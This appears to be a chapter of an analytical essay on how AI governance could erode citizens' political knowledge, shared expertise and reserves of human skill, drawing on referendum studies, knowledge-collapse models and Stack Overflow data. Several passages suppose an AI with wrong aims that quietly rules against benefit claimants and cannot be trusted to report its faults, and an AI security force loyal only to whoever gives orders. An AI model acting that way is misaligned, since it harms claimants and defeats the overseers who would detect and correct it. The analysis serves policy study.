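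The most recent evidence comes from Denmark, where *Policy-specific information and voter competence in direct democracy* (Fenger, 2026) used surveys of the same people before and after each of four referendums on the EU, in 1972, 2014, 2015 and 2022. The share of correct answers about the proposal itself rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, from below 50 per cent. People with less education or little interest in the EU learned about as much as everyone else. In three of the four campaigns, people learned clearly more about the topics that newspapers had covered most. The study had no comparison group without a referendum, and answering the first survey may have prompted some people to look things up, but such a large rise on so many questions is hard to explain without the campaign.

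### How far the learning reaches

Other studies have found no such benefit. Seabrook, Dyck and Lascher (2015), in *The ballot initiative process does not make people more generally knowledgeable*, used surveys of more than 120,000 voters in 48 American states. They found that ballot initiatives did not increase voters' general knowledge of politics, regardless of how often a state used them or how much the campaigns spent. In *Do Ballot Initiatives Increase General Political Knowledge?* (2014), the three researchers argue that frequent initiatives could make it harder to learn about the ordinary institutions of government. Voigt and Blume (2015), in *Does direct democracy make for better citizens?*, compared many countries and found no strong effects. People in countries with direct democracy were no more interested in politics, and they trusted governments and parties less.

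Fenger points out that most of this research tests general political knowledge, whereas a referendum is about one proposal. Learning what a defence opt-out covers doesn't help anyone name the chief justice. This mismatch would also explain why the Swiss effect was so fragile, since all three questions in that survey tested general knowledge. The best reading of the evidence is that people learn about the proposal during the campaign, but that this teaches them little about the rest of politics.

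Voters also learn less about each question when there are many. Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019), in *Overstrained Citizens?*, examined more than 3,500 Swiss ballot proposals. Voters knew most about a federal proposal when it was the only one on the ballot, and less when many cantonal proposals were on the same ballot. Otherwise there was no consistent sign of overload, and people who had voted on more federal questions tended to feel more influential and more satisfied with democracy. An AI government could easily consult its citizens every week, but the Swiss record can't show how well they would cope, because no canton has ever held votes that often.

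In the more likely arrangement, citizens would vote on aims while AI systems drafted the rules and decided the cases. Judging by the Danish referendums, voters would learn what a benefits reform was meant to achieve but not how the appeals system was applying it. They would learn nothing new about questions the AI settled without a vote, because nobody would have to campaign on them and newspapers would have less to report.

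How much harm this ignorance would do depends on the AI. If it sometimes fails, the people harmed will notice many of the failures. Downs's calculation doesn't apply to a claimant whose own benefits are at stake, because her effort can decide her own appeal. If studying the rules for ten hours raises her chance of winning £2,000 by ten percentage points, it is worth £200 to her and costs her £100 in time. Bias is harder for citizens to detect, because it shows only across hundreds of rulings. Anyone who studies them all does all the work and gets a tiny share of the benefit, so it is again rational to stay ignorant. If the AI is both capable and faithful, citizens' ignorance would do no practical harm, and the only remaining objections would be like John Stuart Mill's to the good despot.

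### What the state needs from its citizens

States have their own reasons to want citizens who can read a tax form or run an office. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove many of those reasons without anyone planning it. Their argument about states has five steps:

1. States don't serve their citizens by nature. They do it because citizens can vote and, perhaps more importantly, because the state depends on citizens' work, taxes and cooperation.
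2. This dependence has led states to educate people and give them political rights. Economies needed skilled workers, and armies needed motivated recruits.
3. States with another source of income can afford to ignore their citizens. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most of them live off oil.
4. AI could replace citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages.
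5. A state that relied on AI in all these ways would have less reason to educate its citizens or respond to them, even if it went on holding elections.

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine extend the comparison with oil to companies. They argue that once states and companies earn most of their money from AI, neither will get a return on educating or employing people, so neither will invest in them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline can begin before AI is able to do the work. A student who expects AI to be writing regulations in ten years has little reason to learn to write them now, and an agency that expects the same has little reason to train her. The resulting shortage of trained people makes AI more necessary.

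How far could taxes on work fall? Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − k) / (1 + ε(1 − k))

Here k is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, including AI, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. In the United States about 60 per cent of income has gone to labour for over a century, so k is roughly 0.4. If ε is 1, a value chosen for illustration, the maximum is 37.5 per cent of national income. It falls to about 9 per cent if k rises to 0.9.

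A government in that position would have to tax something else. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models. Final consumers would help pay it, and businesses buying AI from each other would be exempt. The revenue could keep public services running, but the state would then depend on citizens having money to spend and not necessarily on their having any skills.

### Do oil states neglect their citizens?

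Much of the argument depends on a comparison with oil, and the evidence from oil-rich countries is mixed. A review, *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), reports that researchers link resource wealth to poor governance, corruption and conflict. But Norway and Nigeria both have a lot of oil and very different governments. *Margin Play* (2026), a study of oil exploration off northern Brazil, attributes this difference to the institutions a country builds before or alongside production. It cites research by Hodler, Lechner and Raschky on 3,800 districts in sub-Saharan Africa, where stronger institutions increased the benefits of resource income.

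Some versions of the argument exaggerate the effects of oil. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both countries give their citizens free schooling, although neither lets them vote the ruler out. Oil income may therefore do more to make a government unresponsive than to make it stop educating people. People can be well schooled and still have little say in how they are governed and little practical knowledge of how their government works.

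The comparison may also understate the danger. Oil revenue replaces only taxes. An oil state still needs doctors, engineers, police officers and people to run its ministries, so it keeps most of the practical reasons for education that Kulveit and colleagues describe. AI could remove those reasons too, and no country has ever been in that position. Established democracies would, however, already have courts, parties and a free press, as Norway did when it found oil. Whether those institutions would hold depends partly on whether people still worked in them. Norway's experience doesn't show what would happen to a parliament whose members and staff no longer understood the laws it passed.

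### Would the vote be enough?

Perhaps citizens don't need economic leverage as long as they can vote. Most pensioners no longer do paid work, yet democratic governments work hard to protect their pensions because pensioners vote. If nobody did paid work, governments would still have to win elections, and a party that neglected the whole population should lose.

This is a serious objection to the fifth step, but pensioners live among people whose work the state still needs. More importantly, an election binds a government only if somebody enforces the result, and until now people have done that. Kulveit and colleagues stress that soldiers and officials can refuse an order, which makes it risky for a leader who has lost an election to stay in office. The effect of an AI security force would depend on whom or what it was faithful to. One faithful to the constitution might be even more dependable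 than people, while one faithful to whoever gave the orders would remove the leader's risk altogether.

Elections could also lose much of their meaning even if everyone respected the results. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. If all the parties consulted the same few models, their programmes might well converge, and voters would have less to choose between. Voters would also have less to learn from campaigns, since the Danish and Swiss campaigns were informative partly because the two sides disagreed.

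No study has yet measured what citizens learn, or stop learning, when AI does the governing. The closest evidence is about how citizens feel about AI in government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in Britain read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some versions, human officials did the work. In others, an AI did the routine parts well, and some of these added a paragraph about a danger, such as a government that could no longer manage without AI because its human expertise had eroded.

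Reading only about the benefits of AI raised people's trust in government moderately, but it also made them feel less in control. The warning about dependence had a much bigger effect, with 81.6 per cent of those who read it feeling a loss of control, compared with 45.4 per cent of those who read about human officials. People who read one of the warnings also trusted the government less, and about two-thirds of them wanted the state to use less AI. They were reacting to a few paragraphs that had just described a loss of control, so the results don't show how people would feel after living with such a system for years. The results do suggest that efficient service alone wouldn't reassure people who understood that they had lost control in exchange for it.

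A feeling of lost control could lead people to learn more about politics or less. They might campaign against AI in government, which would take a good deal of learning to do well, or they might give up. Benz and Stutzer suggest resignation as one possible reason why French- and Italian-speaking Swiss knew less about politics. These groups often complain that the German-speaking majority outvotes them, so they may see little point in following politics. If citizens came to see an AI government the same way, having a vote would no longer give them much reason to learn.

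### Other reasons to run schools

The second step of the argument, that states educate people because they need them, is plausible but incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed two generations later. Two countries can't show that economic need was the only motive, or even the main one. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work they cite, has argued that many states built their first primary schools after internal unrest in order to teach obedience. States might still have this motive after AI arrives, at least until surveillance made unrest less worrying. But schools designed to teach obedience wouldn't produce citizens who were good at questioning a government.

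A ruler who cared nothing for his citizens would still want some human experts if the AI sometimes failed, because somebody would have to collect taxes when it was down. He would want them even more if he suspected that the AI had aims other than his own. But a few thousand well-paid specialists could both fill in for the AI and watch it, and he might prefer that nobody else understood the system well enough to challenge it. If he knew the AI was loyal, he could do without the specialists too. Protecting itself from an unreliable or disloyal AI therefore gives a state little reason to educate more than a small elite.

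The best reason to doubt that mass education would collapse is probably that parents in a democracy would still vote for schools. But much of what parents want from a school is a qualification that leads to a job. If AI did most jobs, that motive would weaken along with the state's, and parents would have no special reason to insist that their children learn how a budget or a benefits appeal works.

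## Can sensible individual reliance on AI run down knowledge that everyone needs?

People deciding whether to study a subject usually consider only how the knowledge will help them, but their learning may also help others. The MIT Stone Center gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. She mainly wants her own system to work, but if she posts the solution on a public forum, other engineers can use it. The benefit that others get from her learning without paying her is a *learning externality*. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she is better off, but the solution never reaches the forum.

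Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, AI advice improves immediate decisions but can erode the shared knowledge that later decisions depend on. Under some conditions, that knowledge disappears entirely.

### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

A doctor needs to know how diseases work and what is wrong with her patient. Acemoglu and colleagues call the first *general knowledge*, which a community shares, and the second *context-specific knowledge*, which concerns a single case. The two are complements, so each is worth more to someone who has the other. They also assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless alone, just as a doctor who notes every symptom but misunderstands the disease can't treat it.

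The same effort can produce knowledge about a particular case and general knowledge that others can use. A doctor who works out what is wrong with a patient also learns a little about medicine, and some of that reaches other doctors. Her contribution to general medical knowledge is too small to affect her own results, so her only reason to make the effort is the patient. The AI in the model advises on the patient but adds nothing to general knowledge. Its advice gives her less reason to make the effort, and when she makes less effort, she also contributes less to what other doctors know.

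The model measures knowledge as precision, which is high when a person's errors tend to be small. Each person has to make two judgements, one about the general state of the world and one about her own case, and each has to be accurate to within one unit. She chooses the effort h at which a little more would cost as much as it brought in:

D × P(X) × λ × p(Y) = h^(c − 1), where Y = s + λh + A

- X is the stock of general knowledge that she inherits.
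- Y is the precision of her knowledge about her own case. It adds up what she knew at the start (s), what her effort teaches her (λh, where λ is the productivity of effort) and the precision of the AI's advice (A).
- P is the chance that a judgement is accurate enough, given its precision. It equals 2Φ(√X) − 1 for the general judgement, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the same formula with Y gives the chance for her own case. A precision of 1 gives 68 per cent and a precision of 4 gives 95 per cent.
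- p is the slope of P, or how much a little more precision improves that chance.
- D is the extra value of getting both judgements right.
- c sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. Effort costs h^c/c, and c is greater than 1. (The paper writes this exponent as α.)

The left side is the benefit of a little more effort. It increases with X, because understanding a case is more useful to someone who understands the subject. It decreases with A, because someone who already has good advice on her case gains little by studying it.

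The stock of general knowledge then changes from one generation to the next:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + μNh) + v

Here N is the number of people who pool what they learn, μ is how much each unit of their effort adds to the pool, and v is how much the world changes between generations. New diseases appear and old treatments stop working, so if nobody made an effort, X would shrink with each generation.

### What one improvement in AI does

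Suppose that D, λ, s and X all equal 1 and that c is 2, so the cost of effort is quadratic. Without AI, each person chooses an effort of about 0.144 and judges her own case correctly 72 per cent of the time. With an AI that has a precision of 4, she cuts her effort to about 0.010 and judges her case correctly 97 per cent of the time. Her chance of getting both judgements right rises from 49 to 67 per cent. Everyone has chosen sensibly, but the inflow to shared knowledge has fallen by 93 per cent.

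The outcome then depends on how widely people pool their knowledge and how fast the world changes. The table uses μN = 10 and v = 0.59, chosen because they would hold X at exactly 1 without the AI.

| Generation | General knowledge (X) | Effort (h) | General judgement right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 0.144 | 68% | 72% | 49% |
| First with AI | 1.00 | 0.010 | 68% | 97% | 67% |
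| Second | 0.67 | 0.009 | 59% | 97% | 57% |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.008 | 53% | 97% | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.44 | 0.007 | 49% | 97% | 48% |
| Long run | 0.29 | 0.006 | 41% | 97% | 40% |

By the fourth generation, people make slightly worse decisions than they did before AI, although the advice on their own cases is as good as ever. The decline would take longer if the world changed more slowly.

### When knowledge collapses

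General knowledge in this example falls by 71 per cent and then stops falling. Whether it could have fallen to zero depends on c. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero knowledge is locally stable if c − 1 is below 1/4, meaning that a community close to zero will lose the knowledge it has left. If c − 1 is above 1/4, a community with any knowledge will recover to a positive level.

The reason is how people's effort responds when X is already tiny. If X then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls by 75 per cent. With c at 2, people's actual effort falls by only 29 per cent, so they do more than enough to maintain what is left. With c at 1.2, it falls by 82 per cent, so they do too little and X shrinks again. If the benefit of effort drops by 1 per cent, effort drops by 1/(c − 1) per cent. Economists call this figure an elasticity, and the trap exists only if it is above four.

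When the AI's precision is below a critical level, a community's knowledge has two stable levels, one at zero and one high, with a tipping point between them. A community that starts above the tipping point keeps its knowledge. More precise AI raises the tipping point, and beyond the critical level the high stable level disappears, so every community ends up at zero wherever it started. The change is sudden because the high level is still well above zero when it disappears.

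So collapse is conditional, which much of the public discussion missed. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe social media posts claiming that the paper had proved mathematically that human knowledge would be destroyed. They point out that the paper does not estimate how elastic effort is, and the trap depends on that number.

Whether there is a trap depends only on how strongly people respond when AI reduces the benefit of effort, and that will be hard to measure. Kallel and El Louadi propose to estimate how sharply effort falls as AI becomes more accurate, but that fall also depends on how much AI reduces the benefit. In the worked example, effort fell by 93 per cent with an elasticity of just one, because AI had removed nearly all of the benefit. Even a very large fall in human effort therefore does not prove that a trap exists.

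### Why more accurate AI can leave people worse off

More precise AI can leave people worse off even where no trap exists. In the worked example, the long-run payoff, net of effort, is 0.48 without AI, 0.52 when AI precision is 1, 0.50 at 2 and 0.40 at 4. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their cases, long-run welfare has a single peak, possibly at zero precision, and falls beyond it. It falls because going from 97 to 98 per cent accuracy on individual cases adds very little, whereas general knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. They also consider limiting the accuracy of AI as a policy.

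The predicted decline in knowledge depends heavily on the assumption that good advice about a case is useless to someone without general knowledge. That seems too strong for many decisions. A patient who takes the right pill gets better even if neither she nor her doctor understands why it works. The assumption is more convincing when a person has to interpret the advice or combine it with other information before acting, as a minister usually does.

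### Does pooling knowledge more widely help?

In the model, increasing N, the number of people who share what they learn, always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. Public forums, professional networks and search engines all increase N. But the protection grows slowly. If c is 1.2, a tenfold increase in N eventually raises the critical level of AI precision by a little under one unit. When N is very large, the best level of precision is 1/c of the critical level, or 83 per cent in this case, which leaves little room for error if the numbers are uncertain.

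AI might itself pool general knowledge, since a language model condenses what millions of people have written. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to an AI that both advises on cases and spreads general knowledge. General knowledge is still gradually lost as AI improves unless pooling grows fast enough. For each extra unit of precision, pooling would have to grow by about 65 per cent to prevent this if the cost of effort is quadratic, and twelvefold if c is 1.2.

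In a companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI pools knowledge well in the first place. In their model, people each start with one independent estimate of some fact and repeatedly adjust it towards the views of those they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's current beliefs and publishes a weighted average, and people adjust towards that too. Ideally, they would all end up at the simple average of the original estimates. But if the AI retrains quickly, it learns from beliefs it has just shaped, and opinions already repeated within a large group gain still more weight. If retraining is slow enough, some range of training weights improves on having no AI in every kind of society the paper considers. Above a certain speed, no reasonable range does.

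The companion paper also compares a single general AI with several specialised ones, each trained on people who know a particular topic. The specialised AIs improve learning in every setting, and replacing them with the general one makes learning worse on at least one topic. A government might take this as a reason to keep separate systems for areas such as housing and disability benefits. But the model is very simple, and it leaves out the incentive problem because the people in it never learn anything new after the start. Pooling what people have found out for themselves helps, but it may not help if their opinions came from the AI.

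### Would some people keep learning anyway?

The knowledge-collapse model assumes that everyone is identical, lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that this leaves out the people who matter most. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who studied how women past childbearing age help to feed and raise their descendants. Robbins sees a parallel in older experts who teach, correct and write things down because they care about the people who come after them. AI advice replaces the private benefit of learning, but it doesn't remove this motive. Even a few such experts would keep adding some general knowledge after everyone else had stopped, which would eliminate the zero-knowledge trap.

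Robbins is right about the mathematics, and dedicated experts wouldn't need to contribute much. In the worked example, if they supplied a steady inflow of knowledge equal to 7 per cent of what everyone together supplied before AI, the long-run chance of getting both judgements right would be 49 per cent instead of 40, which is as good as before AI. A small inflow has a large effect when knowledge is scarce, because there is less of it to keep up to date.

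The supply of such experts is the weak point. Today's older experts had to learn their subjects without AI, which may take over the work on which their successors would have trained. Experts also need to be paid, and Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets reward advice tailored to individuals, which companies can sell, and neglect the checking and public reasoning that maintain shared knowledge. He would give that work to universities, public agencies and similar bodies. Professional rules can also help. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory medical training sets a minimum for doctors' learning, which makes their effort less responsive to incentives.

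People may also start learning again when an AI's answer fails. *Rogers' paradox* is the finding that easy copying can leave a population no better off, because people who copy stop checking whether the world has changed. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could copy from an AI and found that the paradox persisted unless people whose copied answer had failed worked the problem out again for themselves. This is encouraging when an AI's mistakes are obvious, but it doesn't help when people can't tell that an answer has failed, as with an appeals tool that is slightly biased against claimants.

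Kallel and El Louadi raise another possibility, that people will put the effort AI saves them into harder problems. The model has only one task, so any effort saved on it is lost. If people reliably moved on to work that produced shared knowledge, the model's central mechanism would fail.

### Could AI produce the general knowledge itself?

The basic model also assumes that only people produce general knowledge, which is no longer true in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can now build on the result, which didn't come from a person's effort to solve her own problem.

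Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension on *synthetic data*, meaning data that AI generates without human learning. They add a constant amount to the inflow of general knowledge each period, so knowledge can no longer settle at zero. More accurate advice still reduces human effort and the stock of general knowledge, so the problem is milder but remains. However, the extension holds the AI's contribution fixed, while the proofs of 2026 suggest that it can grow very quickly. If it grew faster than human effort shrank, general knowledge would increase.

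The paper names games, the search for algorithms and formal proof as fields where AI can create real novelty, because a program can check whether the answer is right. Few governance tasks can be checked this way. A computer can verify that a benefit payment follows the formula, but it may take years of appeals and complaints to show that the formula treats some group badly, and people may still disagree about what would be fair. Human effort is likely to matter for longer in such work than in mathematics. However, slow feedback hinders people as well as AI, so this argument supports a delay in AI's progress more than a permanent limit on it.

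A proof can also be published without people understanding it. In the model, general knowledge helps because people use it to make sense of their own cases. A theorem that only AI systems can follow may still be useful, since those systems can apply it, but it does little to help a person judge their advice.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, is the closest thing to a test of the model. A programmer usually posts a question to solve her own problem, and the answer stays online for everyone else. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), monthly questions fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026.

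AI didn't cause all of this decline. Annual questions had already fallen by 39 per cent between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Many users also found the site's moderators hostile. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 makes the later figures harder to interpret. But questions fell by 92 per cent between 2022 and 2025, so much faster than before that AI is very probably the main reason. The best evidence that AI was a cause comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, as summarised by Kallel and El Louadi. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

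*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80 per cent below the earlier trend, and basic questions had declined the most. In a sample of questions about Python, the most popular language, which a language model sorted by difficulty, the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 7 per cent. Basic questions disappeared fastest on topics that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily, where AI had the most material to learn from.

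Advanced questions make up a rising share of the total, but there are far fewer questions overall. Applying Python's shares to the 80 per cent decline implies that advanced questions fell by roughly 30 per cent and basic ones by about 96 per cent. The loss to shared knowledge is smaller than these figures suggest, because the thousandth question about how to write a loop taught hardly anyone anything new. An extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which shared knowledge depends on h^β instead of h, fits this pattern. If β is less than 1, the last units of effort to remain as effort falls contribute the most, and a trap requires c − 1 to be below β/4. With β at 0.5, effort would have to be twice as elastic as before for collapse to be possible.

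Experienced users only partly behaved as Robbins might hope. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) identified active users who had mostly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the following year, they too posted fewer answers. But they asked about as many questions as before, and more often about new topics, which is weak evidence that some effort moves to harder problems. Users who had mostly asked questions answered more, but their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. The model treats people as identical, so it can't capture these differences.

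The counts also don't show that programmers know less. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same discussions may have moved to private chats or company websites. Some of the knowledge would then survive, but it would be pooled among fewer people, which is itself harmful in the model.

### Why Wikipedia looks different

Acemoglu and colleagues write that the pattern on Wikipedia seems similar, but the evidence there is much weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write its own versions of 2,206 popular, recently created articles. They then compared the articles it could imitate closely with those it couldn't, for a year before and after ChatGPT's release. Views of the articles it could imitate fell relative to the others, mostly because views of the others rose. The difference in edits, which are what add to shared knowledge,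 was small and mostly not statistically significant.

Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, examined English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025 and found little evidence that AI had changed the long-run trends. A shrinking core of editors was doing more and more of the work of running the site, but this started long before ChatGPT. Edit counts may overstate what people contribute, because some of the text comes from AI. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that AI's share of the text in new articles is growing. English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block such content.

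The two sites probably differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. Most questions on Stack Overflow come from people with a problem to solve, and AI removes their need to ask. Wikipedia's editors rarely need the articles they write, and contribute because they enjoy writing or want others to have the articles, much like Robbins's older experts. If that explanation is right, the model fits knowledge that people produce as a by-product of their own work much better than knowledge they set out to share.

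### An illustration from a benefits office

Much of what governments know is a by-product of this kind. The following case is a hypothetical illustration of the model, since nobody has measured these effects in a benefits office. Suppose a fruit picker's employer pays her for three months' work at once. The rules count the whole sum as one month's income, so she loses her benefit. A caseworker spends an afternoon working out what happened, corrects the claim and mentions the problem to a colleague who maintains the official guidance. After a few similar reports, the agency changes the rule.

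The picker's circumstances are the context-specific knowledge, and understanding how the rules work in practice is the general knowledge. An AI that settled her claim in seconds would save the caseworker an afternoon. But if it did only that, nobody would report the problem, and the rule would stay the same while more employers began to pay this way. The AI might describe each new claimant's circumstances perfectly and still apply a rule that no longer made sense.

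An agency has some advantages over a crowd of programmers. It pays its caseworkers, so it can make reporting odd cases part of the job. An AI that processes every claim in the country could also detect a pattern that no single office would see, which might improve the rules faster than caseworkers did.

How well that would work depends on the AI. If it sometimes fails but can identify which cases it is likely to get wrong, it can pass them to caseworkers, who would then keep the part of the work that teaches them most. If its aims may be wrong, the agency can't rely on it to report its own faults, and the caseworkers are losing the knowledge needed to find them. A capable and faithful AI would report the problem with the fruit picker's pay and propose a better rule. The basic model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge would then be false, and the caseworkers' ignorance would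 not make decisions worse.

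## Who would pay to keep human skill in reserve?

A benefits agency could keep some caseworkers in practice even after AI had taken over nearly all of its claims. It would be paying every year for a skill it might need once in a decade, much as a household pays for fire insurance. This is worth doing if the AI fails often or badly enough. But the people who decide whether to pay may not be the ones who suffer when the AI fails, and economic models suggest several ways a sensible employer could let the skill lapse.

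### When a reserve is worth its cost

The basic test is whether

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the AI fails seriously in a given year, L is the loss that skilled people would then prevent, and C is the yearly cost of keeping them in practice. L leaves out any damage they couldn't prevent, for example because nobody noticed the failure in time.

A hypothetical appeals office has twenty referees, who each spend one day a fortnight writing rulings without AI. This costs the office £200,000 a year in total. If the AI went down for several months, the referees could prevent £5 million of harm, mostly to claimants who would otherwise wait without an income. The practice is worth its cost if the chance of such a failure is more than 4 per cent a year.

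| Situation | Chance of a serious failure in a year | Loss the referees would prevent | Expected benefit per year | Worth £200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI | 10% | £5 million | £500,000 | Yes |
| More reliable AI | 1% | £5 million | £50,000 | No |
| More reliable AI, office more dependent on it | 1% | £30 million | £300,000 | Yes |
| Very reliable AI, office equally dependent | 0.1% | £30 million | £30,000 | No |

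A more reliable AI fails less often, but the office also tends to send it more cases and abandon its manual procedures, so each failure does more damage. In the third row, the extra damage is large enough to justify the reserve. This can't continue indefinitely, because each time failures become ten times rarer, the loss per failure has to grow tenfold to keep the reserve's benefit the same, and one office handles a limited number of appeals.

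The office will also struggle to tell which row describes it, because even with a 10 per cent chance of serious failure each year, it would have about a one in three chance of going a decade without one.

The test probably sets the bar too high. People usually pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because one ruinous loss is worse than many small premiums, and a government might reasonably do the same. The test also treats each year separately, although a reserve that lapses may be hard to restore. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock that people maintain by searching and experimenting for themselves. Battu assumes the stock is harder to rebuild when little of it is left, because rebuilding takes mentors and institutional memory. In the model, if heavy AI use pushes the stock below a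 threshold, the stock keeps shrinking even after people stop using AI.

In Battu's illustrative example, the threshold is only about 5 per cent of the maximum, so an office could shrink its reserve a long way and still recover, but cutting the last few people could be irreversible. This assumes that a small reserve is hard to rebuild. If it regrows easily, capacity recovers smoothly.

If an AI has the wrong aims, the office may never call on its reserve. When an outage stops the work, everyone knows that the office needs its referees, but a tool that quietly decides doubtful cases against claimants keeps producing rulings. L is then close to zero unless somebody finds the bias. Once somebody does, the reserve allows the office to switch the AI off. If the AI is both capable and faithful, the only remaining reason to pay for the reserve is that an outside event, such as a power cut or a cyberattack,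 could disable the AI.

### Paying for a worker who is worse than the AI

Practice days take referees away from the AI entirely. An employer could instead keep people involved in the AI's daily work by routing some of it through them. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model this choice over two periods. A worker has skill s, the share of tasks she would complete correctly on her own, and the AI has capability k on the same scale. The AI fails with probability f, and the worker then does the task alone. The firm chooses her engagement, h, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the work passes through her hands. Average output is

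(1 − f)[k + dh(s − k)] + fs

where d is how much she influences the result when the AI is working. If she is worse than the AI, s − k is negative, so involving her lowers output today. In return, her skill grows or at least fades more slowly, and she is more useful when the AI fails later.

In one of the paper's illustrative examples, a profit-seeking firm gives up its reserve of human skill even though it expects the AI to fail on 30 per cent of tasks in the next period. The example sets k at 0.5 and d at 0.05. Suppose a worker's skill is 0.2. Involving her fully cuts output from 0.50 to 0.485 while the AI is working, but she ends the period with a skill of 0.24 instead of 0.15. If the firm expects the AI to fail on 35 per cent of tasks in the next period, the extra skill will add about 0.03 to average output, and the firm involves her fully. At 30 per cent, it involves nobody less skilled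 than the AI, partly because skilled workers cost more to employ.

Singh and colleagues separate the AI's capability from its reliability (1 − f) because the two affect engagement differently. If workers can't leave the firm, future improvements in capability don't affect engagement, since a worker's skill matters only when the AI is down. Improvements in reliability reduce it. In this case, the firm puts most effort into its least skilled workers, who learn most from each hour and are cheapest to bring up to a useful standard, and it has no interest in making anyone much better than that.

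Human skill also becomes more expensive to maintain as AI becomes more reliable. Workers in the model learn partly by stepping in when the AI fails, so an AI that seldom fails gives them little practice. With the example's rates of learning and forgetting, a worker whose AI fails 45 per cent of the time keeps her skill if 57 per cent of the work passes through her. She needs 86 per cent of the work at a failure rate of 10 per cent, and 98 per cent at a failure rate of 1 per cent. In the insurance test, C therefore rises as p falls.

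### Who pays for skills that people can take elsewhere?

Employers have less reason to pay for training if workers can leave. Singh and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that firms won't pay for training that is equally useful to every employer. If a £10,000 course makes an accountant worth £15,000 a year more to any firm, her employer has to raise her pay by £15,000 or lose her, so it never recovers the £10,000. Trainees therefore pay for such training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. Firms share the cost of training only when the skills are useless elsewhere.

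Singh and colleagues find that Becker's conclusion holds when workers give little weight to how much a job will teach them. But if workers care a lot about learning, and salary bands prevent employers from competing on pay, a firm can attract people by offering work that builds skill. It then has a reason to favour the most skilled of the workers below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output only slightly and each gain in skill raises their future wages more. Mobility can therefore shift investment from the least skilled workers to the most skilled.

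Capability now matters too, because workers can learn more from a more capable AI, which makes the job more attractive. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement, which may be highest when reliability is intermediate. In the paper's example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. A sensible government would not hand appeals to an AI that unreliable, and once an AI almost always works, further gains in reliability lower engagement even if workers are mobile. The peak also depends on the assumption that people learn best from a mixture of working with the AI and covering for it. It weakens or disappears if they learn from only one of these.

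When workers can change firms, one firm can also end up doing all the training. In another example, two identical firms settle into a pattern where one involves its workers fully and the other not at all. The second firm earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it later employs people the first firm trained.

Becker's solution, that trainees pay for their own training, works badly for skills held in reserve. A young accountant accepts low pay during training because employers will pay her more for her skill every year afterwards. If AI did the accounts everywhere, employers would need her skill only in an emergency, and she would have little reason to pay for it. The cost of training her would fall on whichever organisation expected to suffer in the emergency.

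*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) estimates that producing one senior expert costs €433,000 in tuition, lost earnings and learning time, and that the worker bears 93 per cent of it. The estimate includes five hours of learning a week for twenty years, valued at the average wage, so it depends heavily on how people's own time is valued. But if people stopped putting in those hours because the skill no longer paid, an employer or the state would have to pay for them.

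### How a far-sighted employer can still run skill down

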